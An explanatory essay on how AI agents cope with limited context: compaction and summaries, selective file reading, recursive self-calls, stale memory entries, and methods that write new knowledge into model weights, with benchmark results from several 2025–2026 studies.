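Context windows didn't grow nearly that fast. The usual maximum for a leading model is still about a million tokens, though a few developers have advertised more, including Meta, with 10 million for Llama 4 Scout in 2025. The 30-fold figure described a rapid rise that was largely over by 2024. Since then, million-token windows have become much cheaper to run and more common, including in models that anyone can download.

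Cost was once a good explanation for the ceiling. Epoch AI reports that Google held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive. But at 890 bytes per token, a cache of that length would take only 8.9 GB. The 35 million tokens that Epoch estimates for a year of a worker's reading and thinking would take 31 GB, which fits on a single H100, compared with 11.5 TB for the ordinary 80-layer model. Only the continuous screenshots still look too expensive, because eight months of them come to ten billion tokens, which would take 8.9 TB, or the memory of about 111 H100s, for one worker.

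Memory alone therefore no longer explains why no leading model offers a window large enough for a year of text. Training is probably part of the reason. DeepSeek trained its model on sequences of 64,000 tokens for the first 34 trillion of its 45 trillion tokens, and on sequences of a million only after that. Accuracy is probably another part, since a larger window helps little if the model already has trouble finding things in the present one. Developers can also keep most of the material outside the window and bring back only what the model needs, which is cheaper.

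## Notes, summaries and search as a substitute for memory

An agent can keep material outside its context window and load only what it needs for the next step. The oldest way is retrieval, in which software cuts documents into passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives the model the few passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. In selective reading, the agent itself searches a file for a word and opens only the lines around it. It can also write notes to files and read them at the start of a later session.

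Compaction shortens the agent's own history. The simplest version deletes old search results and file contents, which according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* works about as well as writing a summary. Summaries are still the default in the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many products combine these methods. For example, according to AAIF's *Agent memory*, OpenClaw can prompt the model to save important details to files before it summarises, so that they are kept even if the summary omits them.

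### One task, two compactions

Suppose the billing agent has to stop the duplicate payment reminders, and its harness prompts it for a summary whenever the history reaches 18,000 tokens. The details below are invented, but the summaries cover the six items required by the harness that Belcak and colleagues built for coding tasks: the objective, established facts, changes made, checks run, failed approaches and the remaining plan.

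The agent reads eleven files and finds that the reminder job registers itself again whenever a server restarts. It tries a lock held in the server's memory, and a test fails because the company runs two servers, each with its own memory. It also comes across a comment in a settings file that some customers must get reminders by post. Then it writes its first summary and starts a fresh conversation.

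Next the agent moves the lock to the database. The reminder test now passes, but a time zone test breaks. When the agent writes its second summary, it has only the first summary and the new history to work from. It shortens the failed approach to "in-memory lock doesn't work".

| Item | After the first compaction | After the second | How the agent could recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the task | Kept, because the harness copies it | Kept | No need |
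| Changed code | On disk | On disk | Open the file |
| Location of the fault | Kept | Kept | No need |
| Failure of the in-memory lock | Kept, with the reason | Kept, without the reason | Run the test again |
| Text of the eleven files | Lost | Lost | Open them again |
| Comment about postal reminders | Lost | Lost | Search for it, if something prompts the agent to |

The agent fixes the time zones and finishes, because the summary and the disk contain everything it needs for the remaining work. It would struggle only if a reviewer asked why it didn't use a simpler lock, or if the next task involved the customers who get letters.

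A summary can also present a guess as a fact. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes an early agent that condensed 2,416 memory entries into 106. The agent had guessed from a bar on the screen that the game limited its moves, but it filed the guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as certain from then on. Belcak tries to prevent this by prompting the model to separate observations from unverified ideas.

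Small losses compound over many summaries. The memory in Zhu and colleagues' study lost 56% of its facts over fifty sessions, which works out to an average of only about 1.6% of the remaining facts per rewrite.

### How short a context can be

Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA tested how much these losses matter by running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol under three conditions. In the first, the model saw its full history. In the second, it wrote a summary whenever the history reached a threshold, and the harness kept the conversation within a fixed limit, which ranged from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. In the third, it wrote a new summary after every action.

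| Test | Tasks | Opus 4.5, full history | Opus 4.5, compaction | GPT 5.6 Sol, full history | GPT 5.6 Sol, compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 500 | 70.0% | 68.8–74.8% | 84.4% | 84.6–88.8% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software bugs) | 300 | 66.3% | 64.3–68.0% | 79.3% | 77.7–80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 89 | 47.2% | 48.3–52.8% | 87.6% | 85.4–88.8% |
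| FRAMES (questions across Wikipedia articles) | 824 | 81.0% | 77.3–79.7% | 90.2% | 86.9–88.7% |
| BFCLv3 (long sessions with tools) | 200 | 62.0% | 61.5–64.0% | 39.5% | 39.0–39.5% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 184 | 79.3% | 78.2–79.3% | 73.9% | 73.9–77.2% |

Compaction changed accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus and by −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT. Many of these differences could be noise. The 5.6-point gain, for instance, is five tasks out of 89. FRAMES is the exception, because both models did worse at all four limits. Its questions require combining facts from two to fifteen articles, so a summary written halfway through can easily drop a fact that matters later.

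Summarising after every action also did little harm to scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus went from 70.0% to 70.2% and GPT from 84.4% to 82.4%. On Terminal-Bench, Opus rose from 47.2% to 51.8% and GPT fell from 87.6% to 84.3%. In the median task, the longest context was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. Belcak and colleagues propose training models to work this way from the start, with a written state that they update after each step. Like linear attention, this would use a fixed-size memory, but one that people could read.

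The summaries worked because they were written as briefs for the remaining work. Belcak and colleagues got the best results from briefs that contained a nearly word-for-word copy of the task, the agent's current intentions, and the facts and file locations that the next steps depend on. They found that a model asked to summarise tends to give every fact equal weight and to overemphasise whatever the history repeats. They designed the briefs for an agent working alone, and note that when a person is giving feedback, the summary also has to cover whatever that feedback might raise.

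Weaker models did worse. Belcak and colleagues tested five open models, and all of them lost accuracy on SWE-bench Verified at a limit of 16,000 tokens. Four lost between 3.6 and 13.4 points. The fifth, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress before the next summary.

These tasks are also much shorter than "long-horizon" suggests. When the models kept their full history, the median run on SWE-bench Verified ended at 32,000 tokens for Opus and 18,000 for GPT. The median coding task therefore finished without any compaction at the 48,000-token limit and needed only one or two compactions at the 16,000-token limit. So the results show that strong models can keep working after a few summaries, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens after fifty.

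### What the savings are worth

Belcak and colleagues ran three open models on H100 chips rented at $3.85 an hour and found that a long window makes each generated token 3.6 to 7 times as expensive. They sent requests of random length up to a given window and recorded the most tokens per second the chips could generate. The extra cost was smallest for GLM 5.2 and largest for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can measure how much compaction cuts the cost of serving Opus or GPT. Belcak and colleagues estimated that it makes the long tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, assuming that serving either model with a 16,000-token window would cost a fifth of the list price. Their estimate is probably too high, because they priced the full-history runs as if the requests varied in length across the whole window, although most were short.

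Customers who pay list prices don't get these savings. On SWE-bench Verified, the bill for Opus fell from $420 to between $296 and $380. The bill for GPT rose from $168 to between $184 and $203, because the model wrote more and could reuse less of the text it had already processed.

### Reading only the relevant parts

In the second half of the study, Belcak and colleagues took tests with very long inputs and stored the documents as files, which the agent could search and open a few thousand characters at a time. One task was to translate a sentence from Kalamang, the Indonesian language from the grammar-book experiments, using a grammar 19,000 lines long. The agent searched for a word from the sentence and read 36 lines around one of the matches.

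| Test | What the model has to do | Opus 4.5, all text | Opus 4.5, selective | GPT 5.6 Sol, all text | GPT 5.6 Sol, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | Answer questions on long documents | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG | Compare reports, legal cases or papers | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | Reason across several reports | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a Haystack | Find a planted sentence | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
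| RULER | Find and track planted items | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars | List 32 planted numbers without error | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| BABILong | Reason from facts hidden in books | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

The changes range from −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus and from +1.0 to +30.9 for GPT, but the biggest gains are misleading. Some inputs were longer than Opus 4.5's window of 200,000 tokens, so it couldn't have read them whole. GPT probably didn't receive all the text either, though its window is large enough. BABILong has 550 questions at five lengths from 64,000 to a million tokens. If the questions are evenly divided among those lengths, the longest ones alone contain 110 million tokens, yet GPT's full-text runs used only 69.4 million in total.

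AA-LCR is a fairer test because its documents average about 100,000 tokens and fit in both models' context windows. Selective reading raised Opus's score by 19 points and GPT's by only one. Opus, the older model, seems to have had trouble using long inputs, which selective reading let it avoid, while GPT could already use them. Even at list prices, selective reading cut the cost of the test from $52 to about $27 for Opus and from $38 to $12 for GPT.

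In all seven tests, the question gives the agent something to search for. Searching worked less well on CL-bench, where the user's wording often doesn't indicate which rules matter.

Belcak and colleagues give their own example of a task that compaction can't handle. An agent has a tool that tosses a coin, and it may later have to report the result of any toss. Each result is one bit, so if a token can carry 17 bits, a summary of 1,000 tokens can record at most 17,000 tosses. Their solution is to save every message in a log that the agent can search, which turns a long history into a long input. This works well for coin tosses because the question specifies which toss to look up, but nothing would prompt the agent to search for the comment about postal reminders.

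### A case where the longer window won

*EdgeBench*, from the Chinese company ByteDance, gives a different answer. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 of its tasks with a window of either 200,000 or a million tokens. Both versions had the same harness and could keep files and notes on disk. The version with the longer window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. For comparison, the model's average score over all 134 tasks rose by only 3.2 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth.

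Part of the explanation is that the two studies tested very different conditions. Belcak and colleagues shortened histories that were mostly below 50,000 tokens, whereas *EdgeBench* compares two windows that are both long by that standard, over twelve hours of work. In that time an agent gathers far more information that it could lose, and it has to summarise its own summaries.

Once an agent has repaired a bug and the tests pass, most of its failed attempts no longer matter. In an *EdgeBench* task, the score can keep rising, and failures help the agent decide what to try next. In one task, an agent had to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational wave from raw data. It submitted 224 versions, and only 27 improved its best score by 0.1 points or more. The other 197 contain evidence about which changes fail and by how much, but a short brief can keep only a little of it.

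A third possibility is that *EdgeBench*'s harness produced worse summaries. Running its tasks with Belcak's prompt would help distinguish these explanations. On current evidence, notes probably replace a long window well when the remaining work needs a few definite facts, but less well when it draws on hundreds of small results.

The history itself clearly helps. In another *EdgeBench* experiment, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked on a task for twelve hours without a break. The best of six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from nothing, averaged 36.1.

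Specialised memory software doesn't reliably improve performance. In *Continual Learning Bench* (a different test from CL-bench), Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found that models learned more from a plain record of earlier tasks in the context window than from systems built to manage memory. *Memory Tax* (2026) tested one such system, G-Memory, on several kinds of task. G-Memory raised the success rate in a simulated household from 52.2% to 73.9%, but on a shopping task it lowered the score from 45.9 to 39.5 and used seven times as many tokens.

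### Dividing a document among copies of a model

Searching doesn't help with a question like "How many of these 10,000 messages are complaints?", because the agent has to read them all. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) introduced a popular way to handle such questions. The long document stays in a programming environment, and the model writes code to inspect it and call itself on the pieces. Each call gets its own context and returns only its answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares this to a stack, in which the model sees only the top item. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) reports results on OOLONG, a test that requires adding up facts scattered through a text. The method still worked well at a million tokens, where models that read everything at once did much worse.

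For instance, suppose a model has to count the complaints in a document of 320,000 tokens. Halving the document six times gives 64 pieces of 5,000 tokens. A separate copy of the model counts the complaints in each piece, and other copies add up the totals. No copy needs a long context window, but a mistake in any piece can make the total wrong. If each of the 64 copies has a 99% chance of counting its piece correctly, the chance that all of them do is only 53%.

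Strong models don't manage their own context well without being trained to. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Bryce Sandlund gave models just two tools, one that reads a stretch of a document and one that starts a fresh copy of the model on a subtask. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 sometimes tried to read the whole document at once, and sometimes passed the entire question to a copy, which didn't help. Claude Opus 4.6 divided the work more sensibly but kept working too long. Running it on a test of 100 questions cost over $300, and it still counted too many items.

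Sandlund then trained a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on worked examples. Some showed how to split a document in half repeatedly. Others, for questions where order matters, showed how to pass a running record from one section of the document to the next. Each copy of the model could use only 8,000 tokens. The table gives scores on OOLONG's synthetic questions, where random guessing scores about 0.2.

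| Length of document in tokens | 10,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reading everything | 0.718 | 0.600 | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.479 |
| Small model before training, reading everything | 0.536 | 0.388 | – | – | – |
| Small model after training, 8,000 tokens per copy | 0.606 | 0.535 | 0.561 | 0.464 | 0.470 |

Sandlund concludes that the small model equals GPT-5.4 on documents longer than 40,000 tokens. That is roughly right, but each score comes from only 30 questions, and the small model was nine points behind at 160,000 tokens. On RULER, an easier benchmark, the small model fell to 0.858 on the longest documents while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.954. It did worst at finding the most common words in a text, because it lost information when combining the counts from different pieces.

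The experiment is good evidence that models can learn to manage a small window. The model was trained on documents of at most 14,000 tokens, yet it could handle ones more than twenty times as long. However, it learned its strategies from demonstrations. When Sandlund tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and lets it find its own methods, the model settled on simpler strategies and got worse overall.

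### Notes that are no longer true

All of these methods depend on the agent's stored information still being correct. Retrieval is especially weak here because it ranks passages by similarity without accounting for time. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) points out that if a customer's billing address changes, the old and new addresses match a question about it almost equally well. The search may therefore return both.

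Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, work out when such a memory is worse than none. Let ξ be the chance that the search returns an outdated value, η the chance that the agent then follows it, and *b* the accuracy gained from whatever in the memory is still true. The memory does harm if

ξη > *b*.

An agent that retrieves an outdated value half the time and follows it 80% of those times loses 40 points of accuracy, so the rest of its memory has to add more than 40 points for memory to improve accuracy overall.

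Zhou and colleagues tested this with streams of 160 tasks in which the right tool for a given kind of file changed partway through. After the change, a system whose memory only added entries succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for one with no memory. Replacing an old entry with the latest success didn't help, because the old advice kept failing and there was no new success to replace it with. Their own system succeeded 95.0% of the time. It removes an entry from searches after repeated failures, but archives it in case it becomes true again.

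A fixed program made the choices in that test, so the scores don't show how often a language model would follow outdated advice. *TEPA* also tested a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on questions about facts that had been revised. It got 58.3% right with a memory that kept everything and 89.0% with one that kept only the latest value. But the withdrawal system scored 4% on questions that required linking several facts.

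Other studies confirm that real models follow stale notes. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), GPT-4o had to cross a map with deadly squares. It succeeded 14.4% of the time with an outdated map in memory and 28.8% of the time with no memory. GPT-4o is an old model, but all four models in the study were safer when each memory entry was checked before use than when the memory was trusted without checking.

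A model that retrieves the right fact can still answer wrongly if it also retrieves an outdated version. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two memories that always ranked the same fact first, but only one removed the contradictory older versions. When the model couldn't see any dates, its accuracy with the two memories differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents ignored the correct, latest value in 25 of the 55 cases where they had retrieved it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence it needed to answer 306 questions. The model failed only 36, but 16 of those failures came from relying on outdated information.

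Always preferring the newest note can fail, though. Wu and colleagues studied agents that kept notes on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games and never deleted any. In one game, the agent correctly noted that its piece occupied two cells, but later added a "correction" saying it occupied one. It didn't reverse that change until eighty actions later, so an agent relying on the newest note would have had the wrong size throughout that period.

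The same run, with Claude Opus 5, cleared all 183 levels in the set. The contradictions in its notes did little damage because the harness also kept a complete log of every move, which the agent could check with a short program. Offices rarely have such a log, however, and an old one can't include recent changes, such as a customer's move last week.

Researchers have paid more attention to storing and retrieving notes than to correcting or removing them, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works. Removing information is hard because a deleted record's contents can survive in a summary made from it. But nothing suggests that the problem is beyond engineering. For decades, databases have tracked when facts were valid, and some agent memories now do so too. *Supersede* (Vedant Patel, 2026) also reports the first evidence that training can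 make models better at using updated facts.

### Know-how that is hard to write down

Some people expect notes of this kind to be enough for an AI to learn on the job. Their proposal, "prosaic continual learning", doesn't change the model's weights. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that stay in its context window permanently, and saves fuller documentation on disk. Developers train it to write good notes by giving them to a fresh copy, testing the copy on a mix of related and unrelated tasks, and rewarding notes that help. Each new model receives the notes and tidies them up. If the notes may fill half of a million-token window and grow by 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days, by which time several new models will have come out.

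Notes seem a realistic substitute for remembering facts, such as a customer's lawsuit or a company's preferred invoice format. They are a less convincing substitute for skill. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. An engineer who ignores most alerts but reacts to one may be unable to explain the rule they are following, and a note that says "watch out for unusual alerts" would be useless.

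An agent can store what it has learned in code as well as in prose. In another of the games that Wu and colleagues studied, the controls reversed direction from one level to the next, and in three runs the agent kept using the old direction on a level where it was wrong. Its notes recorded each reversal as a new fact, but never that the direction has to be checked every time. In two of the runs, the agent wrote code that required it to supply the direction on each level. At the next reversal, it found the right direction within a few actions in those two runs, but failed again in the third.

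An agent can also store cases instead of rules. It could keep 200 past alerts, with what each turned out to mean, and learn from them in context. The Kalamang experiments suggest this might work better than a written explanation. At 500 tokens each, the alerts would total 100,000 tokens and cost about 40 cents to read at Claude Opus 5.5's list price, which is affordable for one skill.

But a job involves many such skills, and the agent would have to load the right cases before it knew which skill the situation called for. It would also have to work out the pattern again in every session. An engineer who has dealt with 200 alerts interprets the next one differently as a result, without rereading the old ones each morning. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to change its weights.

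## Writing new knowledge into the weights

A model's weights can change after release if its developer goes on training it. In training, the model predicts each next token of a text, and a number called the loss measures how wrong it was. The less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. If *W* stands for the weights and ℓ for the loss, each step is

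*W* ← *W* − η∇ℓ(*W*),

where the gradient ∇ℓ lists the effect of each weight and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Steps like this produced everything the model knew on release, so more of them could in principle teach it a company's billing rules.

Writing a new fact into the weights is difficult because the same weights contribute to many answers. Suppose a toy model describes each customer by a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the customer's payment terms in days. It correctly gives 30 days for customers A and B. Then B's terms change to 60 days, and one training step adds 30 to B's answer. If the two descriptions overlap by 0.6 (on a scale where a description overlaps with itself by 1), the same step adds 30 × 0.6 = 18 to A's answer. The model's answer for A is now 48 days, although the new training material didn't mention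 A.

This is called interference, or catastrophic forgetting when it destroys earlier abilities. As *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains, training on a new task moves the weights to wherever the loss on that task is lower, and nothing in that loss protects the old task. If the toy model's training alternated between A and B, its weights would settle on values that gave both answers correctly. Replay applies this idea by mixing old training material into the new. Other remedies limit how much the weights that matter most for old tasks can change, or add new weights for each new task.

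Training can also make a network worse at learning later tasks, which is called loss of plasticity. A system that keeps learning therefore has to change its weights enough to learn new things without changing them so much that it forgets what it learned before.

### Whether forgetting is still the main problem

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues that the field concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems. When a network fails an old task after new training, its earlier layers often still hold the relevant information, and retraining only the output layers can restore the ability. Standard techniques already reduce loss of plasticity. Developers also train language models in a series of very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

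Lampinen thinks size is a large part of the explanation. In wider networks, the gradients for different tasks overlap less. Pretrained models also forget less than models trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with size. Much of the older research used networks with only a few layers.

The argument from training stages is weaker for an agent at work. Developers plan the stages, can mix in old material and test the result before release. An agent would instead receive a few narrow facts at a time, in whatever order they came up. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) also points out that replay gets harder as a model's history grows, because there is more to rehearse.

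Lampinen considers cumulative learning unsolved. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better after learning it. Language models can often learn a new task in context, but there is no general method for carrying that learning into later tasks. Lampinen suggests that combining existing methods might be enough, and that the main obstacle is the resources needed for frequent or separate updates, but does not rule out that something more fundamental has to change.

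### Learning from the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning is the standard way to teach a model something new. Developers collect questions with good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers word by word. This also pushes the model towards the style of the answers, so the weights change more than the new skill requires.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, avoid some of this by using one model in two roles. The teacher is the model with an expert's answer in its context window, and the student is the model with only the question. The student writes an answer *y* to the question *x*, and training brings its probabilities closer to those of the teacher, which has also seen the expert's answer *c*. In its basic form, the loss is the average of

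log [ P(*y* | *x*) / P(*y* | *x*, *c*) ]

over the student's answers. The method turns in-context learning into lasting changes to the weights. It relies on the model doing well when it has the example, which Shenfeld and colleagues checked on a test of choosing the right software tool. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 42% of the problems on its own and 100% with an expert's answer in view.

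They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training ended, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

| Method | Answers with every detail right | Indirect questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
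| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

Training on the articles themselves, the most obvious method, barely worked. Self-distillation worked almost as well as giving the model the right article. Storing the facts in the weights has the advantage that nobody has to find the article.

In another experiment, the model learned three skills in turn. With ordinary fine-tuning, it began losing each skill when training on the next one started, while self-distillation preserved them. But self-distillation needs about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning, and it requires expert answers. With a model of 3 billion weights it did worse than fine-tuning, probably because a model that small learns poorly from examples in context. It beat fine-tuning by four points at 7 billion weights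 and by seven at 14 billion. Some forgetting remained, and the student sometimes began its answers with "Based on the text...", as the teacher did, even when there was no text.

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, by raising the probability of those that earn a high reward. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that models trained this way forget less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, while learning the new task about as well. There are usually many ways to do a task well, and a model that learns from its own attempts tends to settle on one close to what it did before. Models fine-tuned on answers chosen to be equally close to their earlier behavior learned and forgot as much as those trained with reinforcement learning, so the training answers seem to matter more than the algorithm.

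The evidence is less clear on how well this closeness predicts forgetting. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the distance between the old and new models explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the *RL's Razor* experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between distance and forgetting was only 0.52, so distance explained about 27% of the variation.

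### Confining the change

Instead of changing all the weights a little, Lin and colleagues change a few of them. They replaced one layer of a model with a table of a million trainable slots, of which each token uses only a tiny fraction. Training every slot that a new fact used still caused forgetting, probably because some of those slots also serve general purposes such as grammar. So they ranked the slots by

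(share of the new material's lookups that use the slot) × log[(*B* + 1) / (*b* + 1)],

where *B* is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample and *b* is the number that use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot that all of them use scores zero, however often the new fact uses it. For a slot that only nine batches use, the logarithm is 4.6. Training then changes only the highest-ranked slots, 500 of them in the main experiment with single facts.

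The researchers taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and tested it on a separate set of general questions. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, its score fell by 89%. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, it fell by 71%. With the sparse updates, it fell by 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts. With most methods, settings that made the model learn more also made it forget more, but the sparse updates could teach it a lot with little forgetting.

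Forgetting can therefore still be catastrophic, at least in a model with 1.3 billion weights that learns one fact at a time. Lampinen expects small models to forget the most, so this result doesn't refute that view. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added the same kind of table to an existing model and also reported minimal forgetting. This suggests that developers wouldn't have to train a new model from scratch, but the model tested was even smaller, with half a billion weights.

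*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a much smaller replacement for a document's KV cache. Training adjusts the keys and values in this replacement, called a Cartridge, until the model answers as if the document were in its context window.

Training the cache to predict the document's text produced a model that could recite the document perfectly but answered other questions about it badly. Training on the text of the disaster articles failed in a similar way. A method called self-study worked. The model writes questions and answers about the document, and training matches the Cartridge's predictions on them to those the model makes with the text in view. The resulting Cartridges performed as well as the full text with 38.6 times less memory, and a server could generate 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The saving would probably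 be smaller with recent models like DeepSeek's, which already use far smaller caches.

A Cartridge can also cover more text than fits in the window. Eyuboglu and colleagues made one from a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang. With it, a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 11 points higher on the translation scale used in the earlier Kalamang experiments than when it read the textbook's first 130,000 tokens directly. Since each document needs its own training run, Cartridges are better suited to material that many people ask about, such as a company's manuals, than to a single remark in conversation.

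### Learning while reading

Test-time training takes gradient steps on the text the model is processing. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called TTT-E2E. Its attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, so anything useful from further back has to be in the weights. After every 1,000 tokens, the system takes a gradient step that makes the model better at predicting those tokens. Only some of the layers in the last quarter of the network change. Each is paired with a layer that stays fixed, which protects what the model learned before release.

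An ordinary model isn't prepared for updates to its weights, because its developers trained it to do well with fixed weights. Tandon and colleagues therefore let a model update itself on each text during training, measured its loss along the way, and adjusted the starting weights so that later updates would work better. This method, called meta-learning, made training 3.4 times slower than usual on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length on which developers do most of their training.

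TTT-E2E needs the same amount of computation per token however long the text is. With 3 billion weights, it processed a text of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention, and NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* gives a speedup of 35 times at two million tokens. But full attention is no longer the strongest competitor. DeepSeek's latest design needs little more computation per token for long texts than for short ones, so TTT-E2E's advantage over it would be much smaller.

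TTT-E2E also predicted text slightly better than full attention at every length tested, up to 128,000 tokens. But most of this advantage came from early in the text and existed before the first update, so it doesn't show that the model retains more of what it has read. In a more direct test, a passkey is hidden in a long text and the model has to repeat it at the end.

| Length of text in tokens | Share of the text within the 8,000-token window | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
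|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 6% | 99% |

TTT-E2E found the passkey about as often as the passkey would fall within the window by chance. A model with the same window and no updates scored 7% at the longest length, so the updates seem to have stored almost nothing about the passkey. On two harder versions at that length, TTT-E2E scored 5% with a number and 3% with a long identifier, while full attention scored 86% and 64%.

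Tandon and colleagues expected this, because their method compresses the text and drops details that look irrelevant. They compare the weights to a brain and retrieval to a notepad, and think an agent's productivity depends mostly on the weights. That may be true of an engineer's feel for which alerts matter, but a customer's lawsuit is the kind of detail that compression would lose.

Poor recall may not be inherent in test-time training. With an attention window of only 512 tokens, the method in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) still found planted items in texts of up to 16,000 tokens, eight times as long as its training texts. But 16,000 tokens is short by current standards.

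What a model learns through test-time training doesn't by itself carry over to the next session either, because it disappears along with the context (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *Nested Learning*, compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. In a transformer, attention adapts to every new token, the layers that store long-term knowledge never change after training, and no part updates at a rate in between.

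Behrouz and colleagues use a chain of blocks that update at different rates. One block might change every thousand tokens and another every hundred thousand. Blocks that update often adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they learned, while slower blocks keep what they learn for longer. When an update erases something from one block, another may still hold it, so the model can partly recover it.

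The blog post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test of this idea in which models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang. An ordinary model that learned in context lost much of its ability in the first language after studying the second. A version with three update rates did almost as well as a model that studied only one language. The largest version of Hope, the full design, has only 1.3 billion weights, and transformers still beat it at finding planted items. Gabe Goodhart of IBM thinks the results don't solve forgetting, though they suggest that spreading updates over several timescales reduces it.

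### Eight methods on one small model

Researchers have usually tested these methods on different tasks, which makes them hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) tests eight of them on the same sequences of tasks. In three of the four experiments, every method starts from Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-weight model, with its reasoning mode off.

| Method | What changes |
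|---|---|
| GEPA | The instructions in the prompt, which a model rewrites and keeps if they score better |
| ACE | A written playbook of tips, added to the prompt |
| SFT (supervised fine-tuning) | All the weights, towards correct answers |
| SDFT (self-distillation) | All the weights, towards the teacher's answers |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | All the weights, towards the answers with the highest reward |
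| SDPO | All the weights, towards the model's better answers and away from its worse ones |
| Cartridges | A trained cache, new at each stage |
| In-place TTT | Some of the weights, with a reset after each input |

One experiment taught the model three unrelated subjects in turn: software tool use, company finance, and biology. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of the gain after the biology stage. ACE showed a milder version of the same pattern. Self-distillation was the only method that ended at or above its starting score in all three subjects, while Cartridges and In-place TTT learned little. Correct answers in the wrong format earned nothing, so some of the apparent forgetting may be formatting errors. Each subject had only 50 to 128 test questions, so small differences in score mean little.

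In another experiment, the model learned facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Half the test questions were about facts that hadn't changed. GEPA learned the most changes, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on those facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. According to the paper, this happens because the method pulls the model towards its earlier beliefs, and the compromise between old and new corrupts facts that should have stayed the same. Reinforcement learning gained 1.6 points on average and did no comparable damage.

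But the fall to 0.15 is probably an artefact of the test questions and scoring. Many Wikipedia edits only change the format or reorder a list. One question asks for São Paulo's twin city and accepts only "Buenos Aires", though São Paulo has many. When the researchers removed such items and gave partial credit, self-distillation's score on unchanged facts stayed flat. Its score on changed facts didn't improve, though, and supervised fine-tuning had no effect. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the final set of changes, compared with 0.17 for SDPO before training. Reinforcement learning therefore still works best on changed facts, but the gain is small.

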